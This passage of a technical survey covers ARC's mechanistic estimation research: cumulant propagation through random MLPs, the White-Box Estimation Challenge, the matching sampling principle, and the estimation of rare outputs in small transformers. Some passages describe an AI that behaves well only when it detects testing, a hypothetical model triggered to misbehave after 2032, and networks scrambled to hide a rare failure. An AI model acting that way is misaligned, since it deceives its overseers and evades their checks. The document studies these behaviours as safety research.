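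The proof's length also doesn't include the work of finding the proof. For example, grouping the smaller numbers requires a value for how far below the largest number a group can safely begin. The simple method Gross and colleagues used to find these gaps took longer than running the network on every sequence, though they thought it would be easy to speed up.

### Larger models

All three studies used small networks and tasks with exactly defined right answers. The networks that output the largest number have no MLP, but even there Gross and colleagues could not find a way to reduce the computation needed to check the part that copies numbers to the output. They consider it an open question whether the method can work for larger models, and think the answer depends mostly on whether researchers can explain such models accurately.

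In these studies, researchers wrote the proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this as the main bottleneck for larger models and suggests basing proofs on a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe activations in several layers with one set of features. It leaves turning the resulting explanations into a formal proof to future work. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes a related method that uses neural network verifiers to find circuits with proven properties, and notes that this method and compact proofs still work only on small models.

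Other researchers have proved more limited claims about larger transformers. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) modified a model about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to make it easier to check. The changes included removing a normalisation step and replacing some attention steps with short programs. An automated solver then verified several properties of a three-connection circuit that closes quoted text with the right quotation mark. For example, it proved that small changes to the model's final activations do not affect the result, but the proof covers only 1,280 chosen prompts.

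*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends findings about one input to a limited region around it, through several layers of a transformer. *BlockCert* (2025) proposes certificates for separate blocks of a transformer. Neither result guarantees accuracy over all inputs, which was the original aim of compact proofs. Combining certificates for separate blocks would also require bounding how one block's errors affect the next, and the worst cases could again add up.

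Better explanations may not solve this problem. Someone might understand a network well enough to know that its leftover errors are small and unrelated, and so expect them to cancel. That would be a good reason to trust the network but not a proof, because the errors could still all point the same way. Gross and colleagues suggest assuming typical errors instead of the worst ones, which would turn the guarantee into an estimate.

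## Estimating a network's average output from its weights

An estimate that assumes typical errors gives no guarantee, but it may be much closer to the truth than a proven bound. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, calls an estimate mechanistic if it comes from reasoning about the weights instead of from sampled runs. In May 2026, ARC researchers published a mechanistic method for estimating the average output of an MLP with random weights. For wide networks with few layers, it is far more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation.

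### From one unit to two layers

If a unit computes ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) and its inputs are independent standard normal variables, the weighted sum is also normal, with mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and the unit's mean output is the standard deviation divided by √(2π), which is 5/√(2π), or about 1.995. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.03, and each further correct digit would take a hundred times as many inputs.

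The next layer is harder. Call this first unit a, and suppose that a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(a − b), where b is another unit in the first layer. The three choices of b below all have the same mean and variance as a, but they lead to different answers:

| Unit b | Relation to a | Variance of a − b | Mean if a − b were normal | True mean of ReLU(a − b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) | always equal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
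| ReLU(4x₁ − 3x₂) | independent | 17.0 | 1.65 | 1.41 |
| ReLU(−3x₁ − 4x₂) | positive only when a is zero | 25 | 1.995 | 1.995 |

To tell these cases apart, we need the covariance of a and b, which is the average product of their deviations from their means. The variance of a − b is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. If we then treat a − b as normal, the formula for the single unit gives the values in the fourth column.

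That answer is right in the first and last cases but 17 per cent too high in the middle one. In that case, both units are zero for a quarter of all inputs, so a − b is exactly zero far more often than a normal variable would be. The problem is milder in a wide network, where each unit adds up hundreds of weakly related terms and the central limit theorem makes the sum nearly normal. The small departure from normality still matters if we want a very accurate estimate.

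### Cumulants

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tracks that departure using the cumulants of the values in each layer. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the covariances, including each unit's variance. The third-order cumulant of three quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. The fourth-order one is the average product of four deviations, minus the part explained by the covariances. Higher orders continue in the same way. For normal variables, every cumulant above the second order is zero, so the higher cumulants measure how far a distribution is from normal.

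Cumulants pass easily through the weights. The covariance of two weighted sums is a weighted sum of covariances, and the same is true at every order. The non-linear function is more difficult, and for that step Wu and colleagues use a Hermite expansion. It rewrites a function as a sum of the polynomials 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on, which have the property that the product of any two different ones averages zero when z is standard normal. For ReLU, the expansion begins

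0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1).

The first number is the mean output. The coefficient of z is the average slope, which for ReLU is the probability that the input is positive. In the full method each unit has its own expansion, adapted to the mean and variance of its input.

The expansion computes the cumulants of the outputs from those of the inputs. For two standard normal inputs with covariance c, for instance, the covariance of their ReLUs is 0.25c + 0.08c² plus much smaller terms. Higher cumulants add corrections to the means. In the middle row of the table, the first nonzero correction comes from the fourth-order cumulant of a − b and lowers the estimate from 1.65 to 1.56. This is closer to the true value of 1.41, but an error remains, as one would expect for a sum of only two terms.

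### One pass through the layers

The user chooses the highest order of cumulant to track, K. With K = 2, the method takes the network's weights and works as follows:

1. Start with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every input, and a covariance of 0 for every pair.
2. Multiply the means and covariances by the layer's weights to get those of the weighted sums.
3. Treat each weighted sum as normal, and calculate the exact mean and variance of its ReLU from standard formulas.
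4. For each pair of different units, multiply the covariance by the two units' average slopes.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each hidden layer, then apply the last set of weights and return the means.

The first layer's weighted sums are exactly normal if the inputs are, so the estimate is exact for a network with one hidden layer. (Bilinear layers also have exact means, but the formula for them gets longer with every layer.) In later layers, the normal approximation in step 3 and the shortened expansion in step 4 introduce errors.

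Step 3 treats variances separately because the shortened expansion is inaccurate for a unit paired with itself. In a random network of width 256, two different weighted sums in the first layer typically have a correlation of about 1/16. Keeping only the first term, 0.25c, then loses about 2 per cent of their ReLUs' covariance, and the loss shrinks as the network gets wider. But a unit's correlation with itself is 1 at any width, so the first term gives a variance of 0.25, which is 27 per cent below the true value of 0.341. The first term underestimates every variance, so these errors don't cancel in the next layer.

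The same problem arises at higher orders whenever a unit appears more than once in a cumulant. Wu and colleagues solve it by also expanding powers of the activation function, such as the square of the ReLU, which lets them compute the cumulants with repeated units much more accurately. When K is odd, they track one extra number that summarizes the most important cumulants of the next order. With K = 1, for example, the method tracks the means and the sum of the variances.

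Higher orders need much more memory and computation. At width 256, a full table of third-order cumulants has 16.8 million entries and a fourth-order table has 4.3 billion, although many are repeats because rearranging the units doesn't change a cumulant. Passing a table of order K through the weights takes about n^(K+1) operations for width n. From the third order up, the largest table can be built from smaller ones. A factorised version of the method stores only the smaller tables, which reduces computation by a factor of about n without changing the result.

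The idea of passing means and variances through a network dates back to at least 1999, when Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton published formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU's output. Other researchers later added covariances. Wu and colleagues extended the calculation to every order and worked out how large the remaining error is.

### What the theorems cover

An ordinary run through a layer of width n takes about n² operations, and the mean squared error of sampling is inversely proportional to the number of runs. Sampling therefore takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues proved that the basic version of their method matches this. If ε² is at most about 1/n², the factorised version takes time proportional to n/ε², which is faster than sampling by a factor of n.

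Both theorems describe what happens as the width grows while the number of layers stays fixed. The weights have to be independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 2/n, the inputs have to be standard normal, and the required error may not shrink faster than every inverse power of the width. The activation functions have to be polynomials, which excludes the ReLU. Wu and colleagues believe the results extend to general activation functions but have not proved it.

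The theorems give an error averaged over random networks, so the method provides an estimate and not a bound, and the error for a particular network could be much larger. But the method uses the weights of one particular network and averages only over its inputs. Most earlier theory on wide random networks fixes the input and averages over the weights, so it describes a typical network rather than the one a developer has.

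The theorems establish little about how the error grows with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, for a network with L hidden layers, the mean squared error divided by the variance of a single run is at most proportional to (L/n)^K. For sampling, the same ratio is exactly 1/N after N runs, regardless of depth.

### Tests on random networks

Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. They measured the error against averages over 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorised method was about 1,000 times as accurate as sampling with the same number of operations. With four hidden layers, it was roughly 10 to 100 times as accurate. With eight hidden layers, it became less accurate than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

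They also compared it with quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the inputs more evenly than chance would. Quasi-Monte Carlo improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. Results for networks with GELU and tanh activations were similar to those for ReLU.

The error fell with width roughly as 1/nᴷ, as the theory predicts, and grew with depth roughly as Lᴷ. In narrow, deep networks, tracking more cumulants could make the estimate worse. Without the correction for repeated units and the extra number for odd K, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider, and the method could no longer compete with sampling.

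These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. The researchers' program stores full tables with many repeated entries, and they left the repeated work out of the count, assuming that better software could avoid it. The program also spends most of its time on a small share of the operations, which run slowly in Python. In running time, it still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, though generally by less. The version with K = 2 needs few operations and little time. For a network of width 256 with four hidden layers, it needs about as many operations as 700 ordinary runs.

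### Events too rare to sample

If an output is 1 when some event happens and 0 otherwise, its average is the probability of that event. In another experiment on networks of width 256, Wu and colleagues replaced the last of four ReLUs with a threshold that gives 1 when its input exceeds 3. They used third-order cumulants to estimate how often each threshold unit would give 1. This took about as many operations as 5,695 ordinary runs.

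If the true probability is one in a million, the chance that any of 5,695 random inputs crosses the threshold is about 0.6 per cent, so sampling will almost always give an estimate of zero. If one input does cross, the estimate is 1 in 5,695, about 176 times too high. On average, sampling does worse here than guessing zero.

The cumulant method doesn't need any input to cross the threshold. If a unit's input is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.6, a value above 3 is more than five standard deviations above the mean, and its probability is about 3 in 10 million. But small errors in the assumed distribution can change this estimate a lot. A standard deviation of 0.63 instead of 0.6 would more than triple it, and so could a slight skew that a normal distribution leaves out.

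The estimates were nevertheless good. The typical error was under 30 per cent for probabilities of around 2 in a million, which are a hundred times too low for 5,695 samples to detect reliably. The method was more accurate than the alternatives down to probabilities of about 2 in 100 million, below which no method did much better than guessing zero. The next-best method used samples to estimate the mean, variance and third cumulant of each threshold unit's input, then extrapolated from them. It did worse because estimating the cumulants from samples was less accurate than calculating them from the weights. Extrapolating from the mean and variance alone did worse still.

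This result matters most for safety because a developer who trains a network on sampled inputs may never encounter a rare disaster, so the network can't learn to avoid it. Wu and colleagues hope that training on estimates from the weights could reduce such risks even if the disaster never occurs in training. However, the rare event in their experiment is just a large output from a random network. That output is computed from a sum of many weakly related terms, so the sum's distribution is close to normal and a few cumulants describe its tail well. A trained network might fail on one particular combination of words, and such a failure may not show up in low-order cumulants.

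### Training on the estimates

Wu and colleagues also tried using the method for training. They used distillation, training a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher network with four hidden layers of width 16. They treated the two networks as one larger network that receives the same input twice, and estimated the average squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs from the means, variances and covariances of the larger network's outputs. This estimate changes smoothly with the student's weights, so the usual training procedure can reduce it.

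The student learned, but slightly less efficiently than one trained in the usual way on batches of 36 random inputs, which took a similar amount of computation per step. One likely reason is that the method has good guarantees only for random weights, and training makes the student's weights less random. Another is that sampling errors change at every step and partly cancel over a long training run, while the cumulant method's errors are not random and may push the weights in the same direction each time.

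Applying the method to a useful network would raise further problems. Wu and colleagues suggest separating a trained network's weights into a part that training has organised and a part that is still effectively random, but they leave this to future work. The method also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs. Standard normal numbers have one, and one could write down the rules of a board game, but for ordinary text we have only examples.

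### The estimation challenge

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, ran a public contest on the method's weakness in deep networks. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains that a highly capable AI system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then, so its developers would want a method that doesn't depend on tests. Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and returns the mean output of each unit for standard normal inputs. The program may use any method, including sampling, but ARC expected the best possible programs to avoid sampling entirely.

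AIcrowd scores a program by multiplying its mean squared error on the last layer by the share of the computing budget it uses. The share has a minimum value so that a poor estimate cannot win by using very little computation. For ordinary sampling, twice as many runs halve the error but double the share of the budget, so the score stays the same. A better score therefore requires more accuracy from the same amount of computation. For the final ranking, AIcrowd runs each team's chosen program on networks that nobody has seen.

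AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) give the size of the networks and the budget for each round:

| Round | Width | Layers | Layers divided by width | Budget in operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 2.2 × 10¹² |

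In every round, the budget is enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs. The rounds differed in the ratio of layers to width, and the error of cumulant propagation seems to depend on this ratio. In the warm-up, the best programs appear to have been variants of third-order cumulant propagation, with trained networks that used the cumulants to improve the estimate. In Phase 1, the ratio was four times as high, and the organisers report that the best methods were mostly variations of sampling.

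### How the Phase 1 programs worked

One strong entry, *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations of Deep Random ReLU* (skibidi toilet, 2026), uses a variation of sampling based on the fact that doubling the input of these networks doubles the output. The mean output is therefore the average length of an input, which is about 15.98 for 256 standard normal numbers, times the average output over all directions for an input of length 1, and only the second average is unknown.

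The program takes that average over 66,048 chosen directions instead of random ones, which can make it more accurate. In a plane, for example, the average of x² over all directions is 1/2. The four directions right, left, up and down give x² the values 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average exactly 1/2, whereas four random directions usually give a different average. The 66,048 directions consist of 129 sets of 256 perpendicular directions in 256 dimensions, together with their opposites. They give the exact average of every polynomial up to degree five. According to the developer's measurements, such polynomials account for about 36 per cent of the variation in the network's output, and the remaining 64 per cent still causes errors.

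The program then runs the network on all these inputs, as any sampling method would. It also uses the weights to replace the sampled means in the first layer with exact ones and to adjust the variances in the second layer to their exact values. It runs 1,344 of the inputs first to find units that almost never switch on, then skips those units for the remaining inputs.

On 100 new networks, the developer measured a mean squared error of 2.6 × 10⁻⁷, using 41 per cent of the budget. The developer also reported that the organisers' cumulant method had an error of 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ on networks of this size, about 28 times as high, and needed three times the budget. A version that needed less computation had an error of 6.8 × 10⁻⁵. These are a contestant's own figures, but they agree with the organisers' statement about which methods did best.

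*A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's LLM-assisted survey of the published entries, supports the same conclusion. In one measurement it cites, the gain from third-order cumulant propagation shrank from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32, where the method also became unstable. Another contestant found that multiplying the second-order estimate by 0.992, a factor nobody has derived from theory, cut its error to about a third. At 32 layers this did as well as tracking third-order cumulants, with a five-hundredth of the computation.

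One team improved cumulant propagation by keeping third-order cumulants and replacing the enormous fourth-order table with a compressed version fitted on other networks. At 32 layers, the error was 77 per cent lower than with the third-order method and 48 per cent lower than with the fourth-order one, but still about eight times that of a method using chosen directions. The team got a better score by also running the network on chosen inputs. It compared the means from these runs at the ninth layer with means calculated from the weights, and used the difference to correct the final averages. This correction reduced the error by 17.6 per cent.

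The survey covers only contestants who explained their methods, and many with good scores did not. Two entries with scores far better than any published method could explain disappeared from the public ranking after a final rescoring. The organisers' statement is therefore better evidence about the leading programs than the survey. Together, the two sources indicate that the best Phase 1 entries mainly sampled more cleverly. Several also used the weights to correct their samples or to save work.

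The organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to give cumulant methods a better chance, though they still expected depth to be a challenge. By Wu and colleagues' operation counts, the published third-order algorithm would need about four times the budget, so contestants could not submit it as it was. The second-order version would use only about 5 per cent of the budget. The Alignment Research Center also offers a prize for the most useful idea. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favour mechanistic methods over heavy sampling, so the winner need not have the most accurate program.

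Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, and a contestant wrote on AIcrowd's forum that the winners would be announced on 15 November. No final ranking for either phase has been found, so it is unclear whether cumulant methods overtook sampling on the wider networks.

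## Whether analysis can always match sampling

The estimation challenge covers only random networks, but the Alignment Research Center hopes for a similar result for every kind of program. Its paper *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls this the matching sampling principle, which says that if random runs can estimate a system's average output, reasoning from the system's structure can estimate it at least as accurately with about the same amount of computation. Nobody has proved this, and most of the evidence comes from random problems that involve no training.

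### Three conditions that rarely hold together

ARC is mainly interested in rare catastrophes. Suppose a second program reads an AI model's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The second program's average result is then the probability of a catastrophe.

Suppose the second program returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold for one input in 10¹⁸, so finding one case by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. A developer who knows this structure can estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them. That takes about three million runs for a rough answer, or fewer if the developer also understands what makes each condition hold.

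This only works if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, each would still have a probability of one in a million, but so would the catastrophe, making it a trillion times more likely than if they were independent. The developer therefore needs a reason, based on how the model works, to think the conditions are independent.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves well until it concludes from the news articles it reads that the year is 2032. Testers may struggle to write convincing articles from the future, because a capable model would detect inconsistencies. But they could fill in the president's name and other details at random, and a tiny share of the articles might be convincing by luck. If three neurons each detect one correct detail, and the model misbehaves when all three are active, an analysis of the weights could reveal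 the danger even if nobody produced an article that triggers the misbehaviour.

### The principle in full

The principle concerns a network design M with weights θ, an explanation π and an estimator G. The explanation is a string of symbols for the estimator to read, and people may find it as incomprehensible as the weights. The network has two inputs, a context c and a random input x, both made of bits. For a given context, the estimator has to find the network's average output over all x. The principle begins

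∀M ∃G ∀θ ∃π ∀ε > 0.

In words, for every network design there is an estimator such that, for all weights, there is an explanation, at most a fixed multiple of the weights' length, such that three conditions hold for every ε above zero:

1. The estimator takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Its mean squared error over random contexts is no larger than that of 1/ε² random runs: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].
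3. The estimator is mechanistic, meaning roughly that it reasons from the network's structure instead of generalising from samples.

E_c and E_x are averages over contexts and inputs, and Var_x is the variance over inputs. With ε = 0.01, the estimator must be as accurate as 10,000 random runs. The same estimator must work for all weights of a given design, but each set of weights can have its own explanation.

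If there were no context, the explanation could contain the average output and the estimator could copy it. A context of 100 bits gives about 10³⁰ different averages, too many to list in an explanation about as long as the weights. The estimator's error only has to be small on average over contexts. A context can itself be a program with hidden structure, and the explanation cannot describe that structure because the same explanation has to be used for every context.

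An explanation is useful only if somebody can find it, so ARC also has a "train and explain" version. A training procedure T turns a random seed s into weights, and an explaining procedure E turns the same seed into an explanation, taking at most a fixed multiple of the training time. Because E has the seed, it can follow every step of training and record structure as it forms. If E took as long as T, it would double the total computing time, which ARC considers a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe.

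ARC does not require the estimator to check the explanation it is given, so a false explanation could produce a wrong estimate, whereas in a compact proof it could only weaken the bound. ARC argues that this is acceptable if the explanation comes from a procedure that followed the training. If the estimator had to check the explanation, its computation limit would need to be multiplied by the length of the weights, which ARC thinks would be impractical.

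### What counts as mechanistic

Sampling meets the first two conditions, so the principle would be trivial without the third, which requires the estimator to be mechanistic. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher's personal account from 2026, gives the working rule that an estimator must never rely on the assumption that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, whether in the whole network or in any part of it.

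One of its examples gives each whole number up to 2³⁰ a score of 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose we check 1,000 of these numbers and find 520 scores of 1 and 480 of −1. Sampling estimates the average score as 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator might treat the scores like independent coin tosses. The 1,000 known scores then give no information about the others, so the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The true average is very close to zero.

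The estimator may check scores at random, as long as it does not treat the ones it checks as representative of the rest. But it assumes the scores are independent, and this could be wrong. If every score were 1, it would still estimate an average close to zero after checking 1,000 of them. To do better, it would need an explanation of why all the scores are the same.

Hilton says that ARC can confidently classify most algorithms as mechanistic or not, but has no definition that would let others check its judgement. This makes the general principle hard for outsiders to test. The theorems on random MLPs avoid the problem because they give the error and running time of a specific algorithm.

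### Why a discrepancy should have a reason

ARC bases its case for the principle on what it calls the no-coincidence principle. If a system behaves in a way that would be extremely unlikely by chance, there should be a structural reason, and an estimator that is given this reason can use it.

Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and returns 0 or 1. A simple calculation that treats its parts as independent gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. If the outputs for all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs were independent coin tosses, a gap this large would be practically impossible, so the gap must have an explanation.

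One possible explanation is that different parts of the circuit use the same input. For example, "x₁ and x₂" is true for a quarter of inputs, and so is "x₂ and x₃". Multiplying the two gives a 1/16 chance that both are true, but the actual chance is 1/8, because both are true exactly when all three bits are 1. An estimator given this explanation can correct for the shared bit without running the circuit.

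Another possibility is that only the first ten bits affect the output, and 502 of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. There is no further reason for the number 502, since a count this far from half is common in 1,024 coin tosses. The explanation only needs to include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter. The estimator can then find the average by running all 1,024 combinations.

With time for only 512 runs, the estimator could run half the combinations and assume that the rest split evenly. Its typical error would be about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random runs. The gain is small because what remains unknown is random, which is why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. ARC expects a mechanistic method that never does worse than sampling to do much better on trained networks because they have a lot of structure, but this is a hope and does not follow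 from the principle.

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a little over a year, explains why he became sceptical of its research. One of his objections is that some facts about a network have no explanation and need none, and that it is unclear which facts these are. The matching sampling principle partly answers this. The explanation has to contain whatever the estimator needs to match sampling, and the estimator can work out facts like the number 502 itself. But the principle doesn't help anyone find the explanation.

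In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, Matolcsi concluded that either the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) research direction was fundamentally unsound or he still misunderstood its basics. ARC's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends his posts to readers interested in the objections. A researcher who has since returned to ARC replied that by 2026 ARC's answers to most of Matolcsi's questions had become bolder and easier to prove wrong, though perhaps not more comforting.

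### Programs stopped after a million steps

If the principle holds in one special case, it holds in all the others. This case replaces the network with any Turing machine program, stopped after a million steps if it has not finished. The principle then implies that one estimator can estimate the average output of every such program, given a suitable explanation. A program can contain a network's weights and the instructions for running them, so this estimator would also work for networks, though a large network would need a higher step limit. For each network design, the program is longer than the weights by only a fixed amount, so the limit on the explanation's length stays about the same.

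This does not contradict the undecidability of the halting problem, because every program stops within a million steps. The principle also doesn't imply that every long calculation has a shortcut. If a program computes its answer from c alone, its output has no variance over x, so the second condition allows no error. The estimator can still succeed if the explanation records that x has no effect, because one run of the program then gives the answer for all x. Even an irreducible process would therefore not be a counterexample, since the estimator has time to run it.

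ARC also considers a version in which the programs are random and the estimator receives no explanation. The estimator would have to find any structure itself, and its estimate would have to converge on the right answer for every program, however slowly. ARC calls this claim arguably bold.

One idea for finding structure in a program or a set of weights is to look for a shorter description of it. For example, AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce all its weights. But using that description means repeating the training, so a useful explanation might also need longer programs that run faster. The Alignment Research Center describes its thinking on this part of the work as half-baked.

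### Random problems and a trained layer

ARC has tested the principle on several random problems besides MLPs. In one, we draw k random arrows from the centre of a sphere and ask what share of all directions are within 90 degrees of every arrow. Half of all directions are within 90 degrees of any one arrow, so a first guess is 1/2ᵏ. For two arrows 60 degrees apart, this gives 1/4, but the true share is 1/3. The same calculation gives the chance that every unit in a one-layer ReLU network is active.

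ARC's method starts with a function that equals 1 for every direction and multiplies in the effect of one arrow at a time. After each multiplication, it replaces the result with the closest polynomial of low degree, which stops the formula from growing too large. The average of the final polynomial is the estimate. Hilton showed measurements in which the error fell slightly faster than with sampling. However, the comparison counted one polynomial term as equal to one random run, even though a term takes more computation.

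The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies similar methods to two other problems. The first is to estimate what share of the ways to set variables to true or false satisfy every clause in a random list, where a clause might be "a or b or not c". The second is to estimate how often we get only 1s when we pick one cell from each row of a square grid of random 0s and 1s, without using any column twice. This frequency is proportional to a quantity called the permanent.

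For the arrows and the clauses, the methods roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors. For the grid, they are further behind sampling. ARC's earlier reported success with grids of 1s and −1s is weaker evidence, because matching sampling there turned out to be trivial. ARC released the details as working notes.

None of these problems has trained weights, so the estimator does not need to be given an explanation. To test the part of the principle that involves explanations, ARC turned to networks with one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer's weights are random and only the second layer's are trained. Cumulant propagation leaves out high-order cumulants, so it may fail on these networks, where training can make those cumulants the largest.

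The alternative from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is to approximate the network by a polynomial in its inputs and put the coefficients in the explanation. The cumulants of the sum that enters the last activation function are then infinite sums built from these coefficients. In 2025, ARC could approximate these infinite sums by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but was still looking for an efficient method for more moderate sizes. According to the 2026 account, ARC still did not fully understand any non-trivial problem of identifying and using structure. Its author thought that good toy examples would be very valuable and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

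### Rare outputs in small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods on trained transformers with one, two and four layers. They built texts of 21 to 34 tokens by drawing each token independently from lists such as Spanish words or pieces of Python code. The rare event was that the model rated a particular token, such as "tree", most likely to come next.

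They ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) texts of each of eight kinds to find the true probabilities. They then chose 256 tokens for each kind, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 2¹⁶ (65,536) times, so ordinary sampling would rarely produce the chosen token.

The best methods used importance sampling, which makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose the event happens only if all six tokens of a text are "x", and each token is "x" one time in ten. If we draw "x" nine times in ten instead, the event happens in 53 per cent of runs. We then weight each occurrence by (0.1/0.9)⁶, or 1/531,441, which gives the correct probability of one in a million. Wu and Hilton used gradients, which measure how the target token's score responds to small changes in the input, to find tokens that make the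 event more likely. The version that adjusted each position separately did better on the smaller models, while the version that changed whole texts one token at a time did better on the larger ones.

Importance sampling works only if it can find inputs that cause the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output. But we can estimate the probability of that output as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ if we treat the function's outputs as random.

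The other two methods fit a distribution to the model's activations or scores and extrapolate to events missing from the samples. The better one splits the final activations for each text into two uncorrelated parts. It combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real examples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target token. This did worse than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling. The simpler method, which fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, barely beat a constant guess.

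These results are only weak evidence about the matching sampling principle. Both extrapolation methods start from random samples and assume those samples represent the rest, which ARC's working rule forbids. They also use only the end of the network. Hilton hopes for methods that make much more use of the intermediate layers, and acknowledges that ARC has not demonstrated the principle for realistic transformers.

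The ranking also depends on how the estimates are scored. Wu and Hilton's main score penalises an estimate ten times too low almost five times as much as one ten times too high, and the penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite. They therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. They cross-validated the fit, but it still relied on the true probabilities of other tokens, which a developer would not have in practice.

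*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment, using a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the method of combining parts tended to overestimate probabilities. The paper also introduced a method that starts with a set of artificial activations and keeps those closest to producing the target token. It copies and slightly changes the survivors, then repeats the process with a stricter threshold. If a tenth survive each of six rounds, the estimated probability is one in a million.

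With similar penalties for high and low estimates, the new method did best on the one- and four-layer models and tied with the method of combining parts on the two-layer model. With a much larger penalty for low estimates, the method of combining parts had the advantage because it tends to overestimate, and it beat the new method. The new method still samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, and it may reach activations that no text can produce. The true probabilities are also uncertain, because a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 2³² texts, which gives a typical error of 48 per cent.

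All these tests used models with at most four layers and a single output token. A dangerous plan might take thousands of tokens and several calls to outside tools. Hilton accepts that a practical method would have to handle all of this, and agrees that the aim sounds "scarily ambitious".

### Structure that someone has hidden

Most cryptographers believe programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that, given two programs with the same size and behaviour, nobody can efficiently tell which one a scrambled version came from. Someone could scramble a network in this way to hide a rare failure from any efficient analysis of its weights. The main version of the matching sampling principle might still hold, because it requires only that a short explanation exist, and a description of the original program might be enough, but nobody could work out that explanation from the weights alone.

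ARC's answer is to monitor training and record structure before anything can hide it. This requires access to the whole training process, so it would not help someone who downloads a finished model. It also relies on the "train and explain" version of the principle, which nobody has proved for any deep network with trained weights.

Even if scrambled networks are possible, they may be rare. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, discuss a precise conjecture about this for random reversible circuits, which map each 3n-bit input to a different 3n-bit output. Of the 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, about 2ⁿ should give outputs that also end in n zeros. For n = 10, that is about 1,000 inputs, and the chance that there are none is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

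According to the conjecture, there is a fast checker that reads a circuit and a proposed explanation. It accepts some explanation for every circuit that has no such input, but accepts none for at least 99 per cent of random circuits. Far fewer than 1 per cent of random circuits have no such input, so the checker can also wrongly accept explanations for some circuits that do have one.

Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true. If it is, that would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves structure an analyst can detect. If it is false, circuits that nobody can explain may be common, and AI models may contain them. Even if the conjecture is true, the explanations it guarantees would be easy to check but might be hard to find.

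Dunbar and Aaronson propose testing the same idea on random neural networks, where the rare property is that no input in a chosen set produces an all-negative output. Calculating how rare this is requires the outputs for different inputs to be nearly independent. They show that this happens in very wide, deep networks exactly when the activation function is non-linear and averages zero for a standard normal input. The ordinary ReLU has a positive average, so a correlation of 0 between two inputs rises to about 0.32 after one layer and 0.49 after two, and approaches 1 as more layers are added. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from the ReLU's output makes the average zero. A correlation of 0.5 then falls to 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two, and approaches 0. Their argument neglects some effects of finite width, and for most activation functions the width has to grow exponentially with the number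 of layers.

### Inputs without a formula

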